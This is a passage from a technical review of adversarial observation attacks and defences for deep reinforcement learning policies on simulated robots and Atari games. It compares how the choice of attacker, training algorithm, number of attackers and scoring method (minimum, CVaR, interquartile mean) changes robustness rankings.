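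MAD is also a poor test of SA-PPO in particular. A PPO policy for a robot draws its torques from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$. If each torque has the same fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence, which SA-PPO uses to measure how far a false observation $\hat s$ moves this distribution, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\|\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

SA-PPO's training reduces, apart from a constant, the same squared distance that MAD maximises. In Li and colleagues' tests on Ant, at a budget of 0.15, MAD cut plain PPO's return from 5,381 to 1,768 but SA-PPO's only from 5,367 to 5,114. PA-AD cut the same SA-PPO policy's return to 2,355.

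On Walker2d the overlap can't be the main reason, since MAD hardly lowered the undefended policy's return either. MAD seems to push the actions there in directions that have little effect on return. PA-AD takes only one gradient step per alteration, so its advantage probably comes from its trained part rather than from a more thorough search.

An attack that aims at the wrong actions can even raise the return. On Hopper, RADIAL-PPO earned 3,706 under the critic attack, 452 more than with no attack. Nakanishi and colleagues found an increase on Hopper that chance can't explain. One of their policies earned 3,228 ± 2 without an attack and 3,462 ± 3 under RS, each over 20 episodes. They had trained several RS critics and reported the lowest return, so the attack raised the return with every one of these critics.

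Two attacks can also share an objective and still disagree, because they search differently. For Atari games, Li and colleagues compared PGD, with ten gradient steps, and MinBest, which they took from Huang and colleagues' 2017 paper. Both try to make the policy's preferred action less likely. The defended policies had trained with a budget of 1/255, and at that budget the two attacks usually gave similar results. At 5/255 they often diverged:

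| Policy and game, budget 5/255 | No attack | PGD | MinBest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAR-DQN, RoadRunner | 49,700 | 2,574 | 23,218 |
| CAR-DQN, BankHeist | 1,307 | 83 | 819 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 1,342 | 1,093 | 733 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 4.9 |

These are averages over 50 episodes, again without standard deviations. CAR-DQN is the researchers' own method, here trained with PGD, and the RADIAL-DQN policies are the ones that RADIAL-DQN's developers released. PGD was a far stronger attack than MinBest against CAR-DQN. Against RADIAL-DQN in Pong, however, PGD left the score perfect while MinBest lowered it by 16 points, so extra gradient steps don't guarantee a stronger attack.

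### Attackers trained with different algorithms

SA-RL and PA-AD specify what the attacker controls and what it tries to minimise, but not which reinforcement learning algorithm trains it. The original versions for simulated robots use PPO, which learns only from recent episodes. Nakanishi and colleagues also trained attackers with soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly.

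Virtual Alternative Training (VALT) is a defence against false observations. Earlier defences of this kind train a policy and an attacker in turns, and the attacker needs its own episodes. VALT avoids these extra episodes by using the policy's critic, which already estimates the return that follows each action, to find the false observations that would be most harmful. One version, VALT-EPS, finds them with gradient steps, and another, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to produce them.

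For each method, the researchers trained policies from eight random seeds, took the median policy and ran it for 20 episodes under each attack. The table shows the results for VALT-EPS on Ant at a budget of 0.15, with standard deviations across episodes.

| Attack on the VALT-EPS Ant policy | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 6,332 ± 748 |
| Random noise | 5,129 ± 2,397 |
| MAD | 5,019 ± 1,923 |
| RS | 3,356 ± 2,408 |
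| PA-AD trained with SAC | 4,944 ± 1,891 |
| SA-RL trained with SAC | 4,710 ± 2,319 |
| PA-AD trained with PPO | 4,585 ± 2,022 |
| SA-RL trained with PPO | 1,738 ± 1,466 |
| Gradient attack on the policy's critic | 1,487 ± 1,176 |

The policy's return was 4,710 against SA-RL trained with SAC but 1,738 against SA-RL trained with PPO, a difference of almost five standard errors. The two lowest returns differ by only 251 points, which chance could easily explain, so we can't say which of those two attacks is stronger.

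The learning algorithm may not have caused the gap, because the search effort was unequal. The researchers trained about 70 PPO attackers per policy, with different seeds and settings, but only four SAC attackers, which differed only in their seeds, and reported the lowest return in each case. Even if all 70 attackers were equally strong, selection bias would account for only about 800 of the 2,972 points. But the researchers could also have found a stronger PPO attacker because they trained more of them.

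Unequal effort can't explain the reverse result on Walker2d. There the researchers tested Robust-PPO, which adds SA-PPO's penalty to a policy with a memory of past observations. Its clean return was 4,323 ± 6, and six of the eight attacks left it close to that:

| Attack on the Robust-PPO Walker2d policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 4,320 ± 8 |
| MAD | 4,305 ± 15 |
| Gradient attack on the policy's critic | 4,162 ± 12 |
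| SA-RL trained with PPO | 4,101 ± 19 |
| RS | 4,097 ± 7 |
| PA-AD trained with PPO | 3,967 ± 889 |
| SA-RL trained with SAC | 293 ± 900 |
| PA-AD trained with SAC | 281 ± 898 |

Here four SAC attackers of each type found a weakness that about 70 PPO attackers had missed. The low average returns and large standard deviations suggest that the robot fell almost at once in nearly every episode. For example, 19 early falls and one normal walk would produce roughly the mean of 293 and standard deviation of 900. Without the SAC attackers, the policy's minimum return would have been 3,967, or 92% of its clean return.

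Neither SAC nor PPO produces the stronger attacker in every case. The paper covers 40 policies, one for each combination of ten training methods and four robots. On Walker2d, SAC attackers were the strongest against eight of the ten policies, and PPO attackers were the strongest against none. On Hopper, SAC attackers were the strongest against one policy and PPO attackers against six. Over all 40 policies, SAC attackers were the strongest against 20 and PPO attackers against 11, although there were far fewer SAC attackers. Some of the margins were only a few points.

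The gradient attack on the policy's critic was the strongest in seven of the remaining nine cases. It needs no training of its own, and it was never the strongest in Li and colleagues' tests. All seven policies were trained with SAC. Unlike PPO's critic, which estimates the value of a state, SAC's critic estimates the value of each action in a state, so an attacker can use it directly to choose which actions to cause.

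A policy's training may also affect which attack is strongest. A critic trained under attack can take later interference into account, unlike an ordinary critic, so an attacker who follows its gradients comes closer to planning ahead. Nakanishi and colleagues report that the gradient attack is especially effective against policies trained with an attacker, as five of the seven were. On HalfCheetah, with a budget of 0.15, this usually weak attack was the strongest in the suite against VALT-EPS, reducing its return from 6,027 ± 112 to 4,647 ± 180, while the strongest trained attacker reduced it to 5,216 ± 159.

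### Attacks that ignore the noise a policy adds

Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, asked whether ordinary attacks are a fair test of smoothed policies. Their S-DQN policy for Atari games makes several noisy copies of each observation and passes each one through a denoising network. It finds the action with the highest estimated value for each denoised copy, then takes the action that comes up most often.

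An ordinary PGD attack computes its gradients as if there were no noise, so it may produce an alteration that changes the action for the exact observation but stops working once the policy adds noise. The smoothed version, S-PGD, draws new noise at every gradient step, so the alteration has to work for many noisy copies of the observation. S-PA-AD makes the same change to the gradient part of PA-AD. All attacks in the table had a per-step budget of 0.05 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and each figure is an average over five episodes with its standard deviation.

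| S-DQN policy | No attack | PGD | S-PGD | PA-AD | S-PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 ± 0.5 | 19.4 ± 2.1 | 18.4 ± 2.1 | 19.4 ± 0.8 | 18.6 ± 1.2 |
| Freeway | 34.0 ± 0.0 | 32.0 ± 1.4 | 6.6 ± 2.2 | 19.8 ± 1.5 | 13.0 ± 2.1 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 ± 8,807 | 17,740 ± 3,718 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |

The difference between the attacks is clearest on Freeway, where the policy lost 2 points under PGD and 27 under S-PGD, a gap far too large for chance even with five episodes. On RoadRunner, the policy kept more than a third of its return under PGD and none under S-PGD. The Pong results are too close to separate the attacks. Earlier tests of smoothed DQN policies used ordinary PGD, so they probably overestimated the policies' robustness.

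Accounting for the noise made less difference to PA-AD. Its trained part learns from the returns of the policy under attack, so it may already allow for some of the noise. On Freeway, S-PGD did more damage than either version of PA-AD, although S-PGD accounts for only the current step.

For PPO, Sun, Gao and Weng found no clear benefit from smoothed attacks. Their S-PPO policy also draws several noisy copies of each observation, but it takes the median of the resulting torques. They ran four attacks with and without noise in the calculation, at a budget of 0.075:

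| S-PPO policy | Version | MAD | RS | "Optimal" (SA-RL) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | ordinary | 4,386 | 3,203 | 944 | 1,077 |
| Walker2d | smoothed | 4,637 | 3,225 | 949 | 1,224 |
| Hopper | ordinary | 2,765 | 1,049 | 995 | 1,190 |
| Hopper | smoothed | 2,910 | 1,057 | 979 | 1,114 |

In six of the eight comparisons, the smoothed attack left the policy with a slightly higher return, and no difference exceeded 251 points. The returns are averages over 50 episodes, reported without standard deviations. The researchers trained 15 agents per method and chose the median agent based on its clean return and its returns under MAD and RS. They ran the two attacks that need more computation only against the chosen agent.

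The largest disagreement in the paper is on Humanoid. An S-PPO policy with a clean return of 6,956 had a return of 6,785 under the "optimal" attack and 265 under PA-AD. Plain PPO, which adds no noise, shows the same pattern, with a clean return of 4,913 that fell to 3,074 under the "optimal" attack and 153 under PA-AD, so noise alone does not explain the gap. MAD reduced returns more than the "optimal" attack did, to 6,336 for S-PPO and 1,766 for PPO, so the "optimal" attack fell short of the true optimum.

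The more likely cause is Humanoid's 376 inputs, which make SA-RL much harder to train than PA-AD. The Humanoid results also use a budget of 0.075 and have no standard deviations, but chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,500 points.

### Policies that train against one kind of attacker

Some defences alternate between training the policy and training an attacker. ATLA uses an SA-RL attacker and PA-ATLA uses a PA-AD attacker. Sun, Gao and Weng added smoothing to both, giving S-ATLA and S-PA-ATLA. The table gives their results at a budget of 0.075, again for the median of 15 agents, over 50 episodes and without standard deviations.

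| Policy | No attack | MAD | RS | "Optimal" (SA-RL) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-ATLA, Walker2d | 4,897 | 4,460 | 2,170 | 5,010 | 2,980 |
| S-ATLA, Hopper | 3,770 | 2,557 | 1,752 | 2,595 | 1,927 |
| S-PA-ATLA, Walker2d | 4,407 | 4,045 | 2,379 | 144 | 372 |
| S-PA-ATLA, Hopper | 3,737 | 2,631 | 1,839 | 1,655 | 1,950 |

On Walker2d, the S-ATLA policy lost no return to SA-RL, the kind of attack it had trained against, but lost more than half its return to RS. Testing it only with SA-RL would have overstated its robustness by 2,840 points. On Hopper, RS and PA-AD also reduced the S-ATLA policy's return more than SA-RL did.

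Training a policy against an attack doesn't always protect it from that attack. On Walker2d, S-PA-ATLA had trained against PA-AD, yet a new PA-AD attacker reduced its return to 372. The S-PPO policy, which had trained without any attacker, kept a return of 1,077. On Hopper, S-PA-ATLA did better, with a return of 1,950 compared with 1,190 for S-PPO.

Nakanishi and colleagues obtained similar results for PA-ATLA without smoothing, in a version that also included SA-PPO's penalty. On Walker2d, at a budget of 0.05, the policy earned 3,370 ± 1,169 with no attack, 2,341 ± 919 under RS, 1,834 ± 909 under PA-AD trained with PPO (the kind of attacker it had faced in training) and 1,625 ± 1,791 under PA-AD trained with SAC. With 20 episodes per attack, the differences between the three returns under attack are within about two standard errors, so there is no evidence here that training against PA-AD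 protected the policy from PA-AD in particular.

An ATLA policy for Ant was trained with SA-PPO's penalty against an SA-RL attacker that used PPO. Its return fell from 5,433 ± 97 without an attack to 5,247 ± 142 against SA-RL trained with SAC, and to 2,726 ± 58 against SA-RL trained with PPO. The kind of attacker it had trained against therefore did far more damage, though the PPO attack also had about 70 attempts and the SAC attack had four.

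A likely reason is that the policy keeps changing during training, so the attacker has limited time to find a weakness. An evaluator can train a new attacker against the finished policy for as long as necessary, and can repeat the training with other settings. Andam and colleagues found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one method often work badly against another.

### What a suite of five to ten attacks cannot show

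Li and colleagues tested 24 policies against a suite of six attacks. If the strongest attack on each policy were left out, the minimum return would rise by more than about 420 points for half of the policies, and by more than 500 for 11 of them. The largest rise would be on Ant, where SA-PPO's minimum would go from 2,355 to 4,227 without PA-AD. Leaving out an attack at random would usually change nothing, because only one of the six sets the minimum, but a reader could not tell from the other five results whether the missing attack was that one.

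Agreement between attacks is weak evidence of robustness for the same reason. One version of CAR-PPO on HalfCheetah kept at least 4,860 of its 5,053 points under all six attacks at a budget of 0.15, and it may be as robust as it looks. But the Robust-PPO policy on Walker2d also looked robust under six attacks, including two types of trained attacker. It no longer looked robust when the researchers trained the attackers with a different algorithm.

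A suite of attacks also can't show how robust a training method is in general, because it measures particular policies. With CAR-PPO, Li and colleagues varied a coefficient that controls how strongly training concentrates on the most harmful alterations. For one version of the method, three values of the coefficient gave minimum returns of 1,098, 4,303 and 1,362 on Walker2d, and 601, 1,103 and 1,652 on Hopper. The main comparison used the policy with the highest minimum in each environment. The Hopper policy with a minimum of 601 had a return of 2,444 under PA-AD, so its weakness appeared only under other attacks.

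Sun, Gao and Weng reported the median agent, which avoids picking out the best result. But they chose it without using the trained attackers, SA-RL and PA-AD, and an agent with median returns under MAD and RS may be unusually strong or weak against them.

The results for WocaR-PPO on Walker2d illustrate the problem. Both Li and colleagues and Nakanishi and colleagues trained it with its developers' code for 2 million steps and attacked it at a budget of 0.05:

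| WocaR-PPO on Walker2d | Li and colleagues | Nakanishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4,226 | 4,579 ± 127 |
| MAD | 4,373 | 4,630 ± 106 |
| RS | 3,358 | 3,791 ± 1,045 |
| SA-RL trained with PPO | 2,385 | 4,441 ± 723 |
| PA-AD trained with PPO | 1,064 | 4,376 ± 82 |
| Episodes per attack | 50 | 20 |
| Policy reported | medium performance, 17 agents trained | median of eight seeds |

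The two groups report fairly similar clean returns and fairly similar returns under MAD and RS, but their returns under PA-AD differ by more than 3,300 points. Nakanishi and colleagues may have trained a more robust policy, or their PA-AD attackers may have missed a weakness that Li and colleagues' attackers found. Telling these explanations apart would require running each group's attackers, retrained where necessary, against the other group's policy.

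## Tests against thousands of trained attackers

In September 2026, Amine Andam, Jamal Bentahar and Mustapha Hedabou published two studies that test each policy against 2,328 trained attackers. By their count, earlier papers used between 30 and 216. Using more attackers should reduce the risk that a policy looks robust only because none of the attackers was trained well.

Andam and colleagues introduced a training method called Advis. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* introduced a family of methods called RaC, short for "robustness as a constraint". The main tests in both studies use HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with per-step budgets of 0.15, 0.075 and 0.05 respectively.

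### The attackers and their cost

Both studies ran RS, SA-RL and PA-AD. For each attack, the researchers listed a few values for every training setting and trained attackers with every combination, which is called grid search.

| Attack | Settings varied (number of values) | Combinations | Attackers | CPU-hours per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS | learning rate (6), weight of the stabilising term (6), update rate of the critic's slow copy (4) | 144 | 432 | 172 |
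| SA-RL | two learning rates (5 each), bonus for random exploration (2), squashed output (2), initial randomness (2) | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | two learning rates (6 each), activation function (2), exploration bonus (3), limit on each update (2) | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| Total | | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

There are three times as many attackers as distinct settings because Andam and colleagues trained each PA-AD setting with three random seeds. The main text of the RaC paper describes all 2,328 attackers as different settings, but its appendix lists the same grid and mentions three seeds, so there are 776 distinct settings. Repeating a setting with another seed protects against an unlucky training run, but it doesn't test a different way of training the attacker.

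Earlier searches were smaller. Sun and colleagues trained 30 RS critics and 50 PA-AD attackers per policy. Liang, Sun and colleagues, who introduced WocaR in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), trained 30 RS critics and 100 attackers for each attack that uses reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues typically trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers, with learning rates that spanned a tenfold range, from 0.3 to 3 times those used in training. The 2026 grid for PA-AD spans a hundredfold range of learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.01.

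An evaluator must repeat the sweep for every policy, because each attacker learns to exploit one policy. Each SA-RL and PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million steps, the same number as the policy. RS critics trained for either 200,000 or 1 million steps. Altogether, the attackers against one policy trained for about 4.2 billion steps, roughly 2,000 times as many as the policy. Each attacker then ran against the policy for 1,000 episodes.

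One sweep takes 1,382 CPU-hours, which would be about 22 hours on a 64-core machine. The RaC paper covers eight training methods on three robots, which took 33,168 CPU-hours, or about three weeks on the same machine. That total excludes the attacks the researchers ran to choose which policies to report.

### Whether attacker settings carry over to other policies

A sweep would be much cheaper if the settings that work best against one policy also worked against others. Andam and colleagues tested this by running 432 PA-AD settings against policies from six defences. For each defence they kept the 5% of settings that left the lowest returns, about 22 settings. They then compared these sets in pairs by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

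$$\mathrm{Jaccard}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The similarity ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If two sets of 22 share five settings, the similarity is 5/39, or about 0.13. Two sets of 22 drawn at random from the 432 would share about one setting, for a similarity of about 0.03.

The similarity between defences was low. The researchers concluded that evaluators should tune attackers afresh for each policy.

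Part of the low overlap may be due to noise. If 60 settings are almost equally strong, which 22 of them rank highest depends on chance, and even two sweeps against the same policy would overlap little. Comparing the best settings found with different seeds against a single policy would show how large this effect is.

The test also measures overlap in settings, not the difference in return. Suppose the best settings for policy A reduce policy B's return to 610, while the best settings for B reduce it to 600. Reusing A's settings would then leave B's return only 10 points higher, even if the two sets had nothing in common. The result therefore supports tuning afresh for each policy, but does not show how much higher the measured return would be without it.

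An attacker's settings may matter less against weak policies. Sun and colleagues reported that PA-AD is less sensitive to its settings than SA-RL. In one check, they varied a weight in PA-AD's calculation of alterations from 0.2 to 5, and the return of an undefended Walker2d policy stayed between 795 and 954. That weight isn't among the settings in the 2026 grid, and many attackers may succeed against a policy with no defence.

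Random search draws settings at random from the same ranges as the grid and takes less computation. Andam and colleagues compared the two using RS attacks on PA-ATLA policies, with random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings. None found a stronger attack than the grid did, but the larger searches came closer.

This is roughly the result expected by chance. At least one of $n$ random draws lands in the strongest fraction $q$ of settings with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For the strongest 5%, the probability is 30% with seven draws and 94% with 56. For the strongest 1%, it is only 43% with 56 draws.

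The grid also had the advantage of more settings, 144 against at most 56. A fairer comparison would give both searches the same number of attackers. Based on the average CPU time per RS attacker, 56 of them take about 22 CPU-hours, compared with 172 for the full RS grid. Random search may therefore be good enough for a first screening. The researchers prefer a grid for final evaluations because it is deterministic and adds no further randomness to the results.

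### Choosing a score for thousands of returns

A sweep produces thousands of returns per policy, and which policy looks best can depend on how those returns are summarised. Andam and colleagues illustrate this with five policies, each tested against 432 PA-AD attackers. Only Agent 5 avoids catastrophic returns under every attacker. Agent 1 has the highest mean and median return, even though some attackers make it fail completely.

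For example, suppose 100 attackers test two policies. Policy A gets a return of 4,000 against 96 of them and 200 against the other four. Policy B gets 3,000 against 97 and 2,500 against the other three.

| Score | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 200 | 2,500 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 960 | 2,700 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 2,480 | 2,850 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 3,240 | 2,925 |
| Mean | 3,848 | 2,985 |
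| Median | 4,000 | 3,000 |

To compute CVaR, sort the returns from lowest to highest, $J_{(1)}\le\dots\le J_{(n)}$, and average the first $k=\alpha n$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}J_{(i)}.$$

Policy A's worst 5% consists of four returns of 200 and one of 4,000, which average 960. Policy B scores higher if the tail contains at most 13 attackers, and policy A scores higher if it contains more.

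*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to episodes and gives an equivalent definition of it as the expected return under the worst permitted reweighting of the episodes. Applied to attackers, CVaR is the expected return against an opponent who picks an attacker at random, with probabilities chosen to minimize that return and none above $1/(\alpha n)$.

A real opponent who can test attackers before using them has no reason to accept such a limit, so the minimum better estimates what that opponent could do. CVaR and the mean are more relevant when an opponent can train only a few attackers and can't tell which is strongest. CVaR also has less selection bias than the minimum because it averages over several attackers.

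CVaR over attackers has a weakness that CVaR over episodes lacks, because the evaluator chooses how many weak attackers to include, while the environment determines how often bad episodes occur. Suppose the evaluator adds 100 harmless attackers to the example, and policy A earns 4,000 against each of them while policy B earns 3,000. The worst 10% now contains 20 attackers instead of ten, and the scores become 3,240 for A and 2,925 for B. This reverses the ranking, although the policies, the strong attackers and the minimum returns are unchanged. A grid with many poor learning rates has the same effect, so a CVaR is hard to interpret without a list of the attackers' settings.

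On Walker2d, the choice of tail determines whether Advis or SA-Reg, the penalty on changed actions that SA-PPO uses, has the higher CVaR. Advis has the higher CVaR when the tail covers up to about 2% of attackers, and SA-Reg does for larger tails. The SA-Reg policy has a much higher clean return than the Advis policy (6,129 against 4,627) but a much lower minimum return (401 against 2,155).

The crossing point indicates how rare the damaging attackers are. If the tail includes all three types of attack, 2% is about 47 attackers. SA-Reg's average return over these 47 is about the same as Advis's, so it must be at least 2,155. Assuming that no attack raises SA-Reg's return above its clean return, at most 36 of the 2,328 attackers can have pushed SA-Reg's return below 1,000. An evaluator who drew 30 attackers at random from the sweep would then have had at least a 60% chance of missing all of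 them. With 216 attackers, the chance could have been as low as 3%.

The researchers also report CVaR values for policies trained with A3C, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and attacked only with RS. The table shows the results for Hopper and Walker2d.

| A3C policy | Minimum | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg, Hopper | 992 | 995 | 999 |
| Radial, Hopper | 955 | 980 | 1,016 |
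| Advis, Hopper | 996 | 1,008 | 1,022 |
| SA-Reg, Walker2d | 714 | 750 | 993 |
| Radial, Walker2d | 1,726 | 1,745 | 1,766 |
| Advis, Walker2d | 2,170 | 2,263 | 2,437 |

On Hopper, SA-Reg scores higher than Radial on the minimum return and on the worst 1% of attackers, but lower on the worst 5%. These differences are small, and the worst 1% of 432 attackers is only about four attackers. On Walker2d, all three scores give the same ranking.

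### The lowest returns in the sweeps

Advis tries to estimate, during training, how much a policy would earn under attack without running an attacker. It first computes bounds on the actions that the policy could take for any allowed observation. From these it builds an approximate worst-case policy $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$, which gives actions that turned out well the lowest possible probability and actions that turned out badly the highest. It then reweights the returns $R(\tau_i)$ of $N$ episodes already collected with the policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$:

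$$\hat J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\prod_{t}\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t^i|s_t^i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t^i|s_t^i)}\right]R(\tau_i).$$

Episodes that would be more likely under attack therefore get more weight. Training can maximise this estimate or penalise its distance from the clean return. The product of the ratios is unstable over long episodes. If every ratio were 0.99, the weight after 1,000 steps would be about 0.00004. Advis therefore uses shorter stretches of each episode and estimators that vary less. The resulting estimate guides training but does not certify a return.

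RaC treats robustness as a limit on the loss from attacks. Two versions, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, maximise the clean return while requiring that

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\le\eta\,|J(\pi)|,$$

where $\eta$ is the share of return that the user is willing to lose. If an estimate of the loss exceeds the limit, the method increases the weight on robustness, and otherwise it lowers the weight. RaC-Mono instead requires that the estimated worst-case return never falls from one update to the next.

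The table combines the main results of both papers. Each cell gives the clean return, followed by the minimum over all attackers.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
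| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| Radial + SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR + SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

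Adding SA-Reg makes the largest difference. On HalfCheetah, WocaR alone has a clean return of 5,666, one of the best in the table, but its minimum of −89 is the worst. With SA-Reg, its clean return is 4,786 and its minimum is 4,397. On Walker2d, SA-Reg raises WocaR's minimum from 185 to 4,444.

This affects the claim that Advis is the most robust method. Andam and colleagues compared it with Radial, WocaR and the other older methods without SA-Reg, and Advis had the highest minimum on all three robots. But with SA-Reg, Radial and WocaR both beat Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and Advis keeps its lead only on Hopper. The RaC paper leaves out Advis, whose minimum on Hopper is higher than that of any RaC method.

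Advis's lead on Hopper also shrinks at larger budgets. Under RS, Advis had a return of 2,006 and SA-Reg 1,366 at a budget of 0.05. At 0.1, the returns were 1,116 and 1,079, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

RaC-Radial's results on HalfCheetah show why testing with one attack is not enough, even after thorough tuning. Under RS, RaC-Radial scores 4,681 and Radial with SA-Reg scores 4,614. Under SA-RL, RaC-Radial drops to 3,728, while Radial with SA-Reg scores 4,620. RaC-Radial's minimum return is therefore 886 points lower. Under RS, a tolerance $\eta$ of 20% gave RaC-Radial much better results on this robot than 10% or 50%, but testing only with RS would have missed the resulting policy's weakness to SA-RL.

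The loss can exceed the tolerance. RaC-SA was trained on Hopper with a tolerance of 20%, but its reported return fell by 53%, from 2,276 to 1,074. Training limits an estimate of the discounted loss. The implementation also drops some terms of the theoretical bound and replaces true maxima with the largest values seen so far.

With so many attackers, the three attack types usually leave a policy with similar returns. Across the 33 different policies in the two papers, the median gap between a policy's lowest and highest returns under RS, SA-RL and PA-AD is about 200 points. It is also about 200 for Hopper and Walker2d alone, compared with about 840 for the eight Hopper and Walker2d policies of Li and colleagues tabulated earlier. The policies and the way of averaging differ, but the contrast suggests that poorly tuned attackers caused some of the earlier disagreement. Large gaps still occur.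 For PA-ATLA on Walker2d, RS left a return of 1,624, while the other two attacks left at least 3,737.

PA-AD took 68% of the computing time but was the strongest attack against only four of the 33 policies. Without it, the minimum returns of three of those policies would have risen by about 200 points or less, and that of the fourth, RaC-Mono on Walker2d, would have risen from 1,603 to 2,667. RS took 12% of the time and was the strongest attack against 17 policies, although often by a small margin. SA-RL was the strongest against the other 12. An evaluator with limited computing time could therefore start with RS and SA-RL, which together took about a third of the total time.

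### How the protocol affects the scores

Both papers summarise the 1,000 episodes under each attacker by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended this measure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) for comparing algorithms from a few training runs on many tasks, where a single unusual run can distort the mean. An evaluator with 1,000 episodes per attacker has less need for this protection, and the episodes with the lowest returns are often the failures that a robustness test should detect.

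Up to a quarter of episodes can end in a fall without lowering the interquartile mean much, and the published standard deviations suggest that this happened. Under RS, RaC-Radial on Walker2d has an interquartile mean of 4,849 and a standard deviation of 2,002. If failed episodes earned about 200 and all others about 4,849, that standard deviation would mean that about 25% of episodes failed, and the ordinary mean would be about 3,700. The same calculation for PA-AD, with an interquartile mean of 4,644 and a standard deviation of 1,333, gives an ordinary mean of about 4,200. RS would then be the stronger attack, although PA-AD has the lower published interquartile mean.

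The measure can also make a policy look worse than it is. The SA-Reg policy on Walker2d has a minimum return of 401 with a standard deviation of 2,097. If about 16% of episodes earned the clean return of 6,129, the ordinary mean would be about 1,300. The researchers' software saves every episode's return and computes the mean, so they could report both without new experiments.

Both studies screened candidate policies with a few attackers (20 drawn at random for Advis, 40 RS attackers for RaC), then reported the policy that did best in the full sweep. Choosing the best result favours policies whose attackers happened to train badly, so the reported scores are probably too high.

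This advantage grows with the number of candidates, which differed between methods. The published search for Advis covers at least 90 combinations of training settings, compared with at most 72 for SA-Reg. Because each attacker setting has three seeds, the evaluator could partly correct for this advantage by choosing the policy using attackers from two seeds and reporting its minimum return over the 776 attackers from the third. The correction would be only partial because these attackers would share their settings, though not their seeds, with the ones used for selection.

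Older papers often reported a typical policy instead of the best one. Sun and colleagues reported the policy with medium robustness out of 21, and Liang and colleagues chose policies with medium performance from 30. Differences between old and new minima therefore have several causes besides the number of attackers:

| Method and robot | Minimum in Sun and colleagues | Minimum in Andam and colleagues |
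|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO / SA-Reg, Hopper | 856 | 1,129 |
| SA-PPO / SA-Reg, HalfCheetah | 2,512 | 3,796 |
| SA-PPO / SA-Reg, Walker2d | 1,042 | 401 |
| ATLA, Hopper | 1,232 | 869 |
| ATLA, HalfCheetah | 2,576 | 343 |
| ATLA, Walker2d | 1,224 | 222 |

Stronger attacks can't be the only change, because they would have lowered every minimum or left it the same, and SA-PPO's minimum rose on two of the three robots. For these robots, Sun and colleagues trained their defended policies for 5 million steps, while Andam and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million on a newer version of the simulator.

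Andam and colleagues also rewrote all the older methods, partly to correct errors. SA-PPO's training can search for harmful observations by following a gradient with added noise. The search starts at the true observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs the noise to move. A bug in the original code reduced the noise almost to zero early in training, so the search could stall. Later projects built on that code had the same bug. The published code for Radial used a different training loss from the one in its paper, and the code for WocaR left out the weights that should focus training on critical states.

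The rewritten versions of Radial, WocaR and the ATLA methods also lack the SA-Reg penalty, which earlier work had often added. The researchers removed it to measure what each method contributes by itself. But a weighted form of this penalty is one of WocaR's three components in Liang and colleagues' paper, so the minimum of −89 comes from an incomplete version of the published method. With SA-Reg, WocaR's minimum on Hopper is 1,151, close to the 1,171 that Li and colleagues measured with six types of attack. On Walker2d it is 4,444, far above the 1,064 that Li and colleagues measured. WocaR's low scores in the Advis study therefore come mainly from the missing penalty and are poor evidence that earlier papers used too few attackers.

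All 1,896 SA-RL and PA-AD attackers were trained with PPO. The Robust-PPO policy that Nakanishi and colleagues tested on Walker2d withstood attackers trained with PPO but not those trained with SAC. Testing more PPO settings might have exposed the same weakness, but varying only PPO's settings can't show whether another algorithm would find a stronger attack. Adding four SAC attackers of each type would increase the number of attackers per policy by only 0.3%.

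## Averages over attacks and scores relative to clean performance

The minimum over a suite is the return under the most damaging attack alone. Many benchmarks instead average returns over attacks or budgets, or divide the attacked return by the clean return. These scores measure different things from the minimum and can rank the same policies differently.

### What an average over attacks estimates

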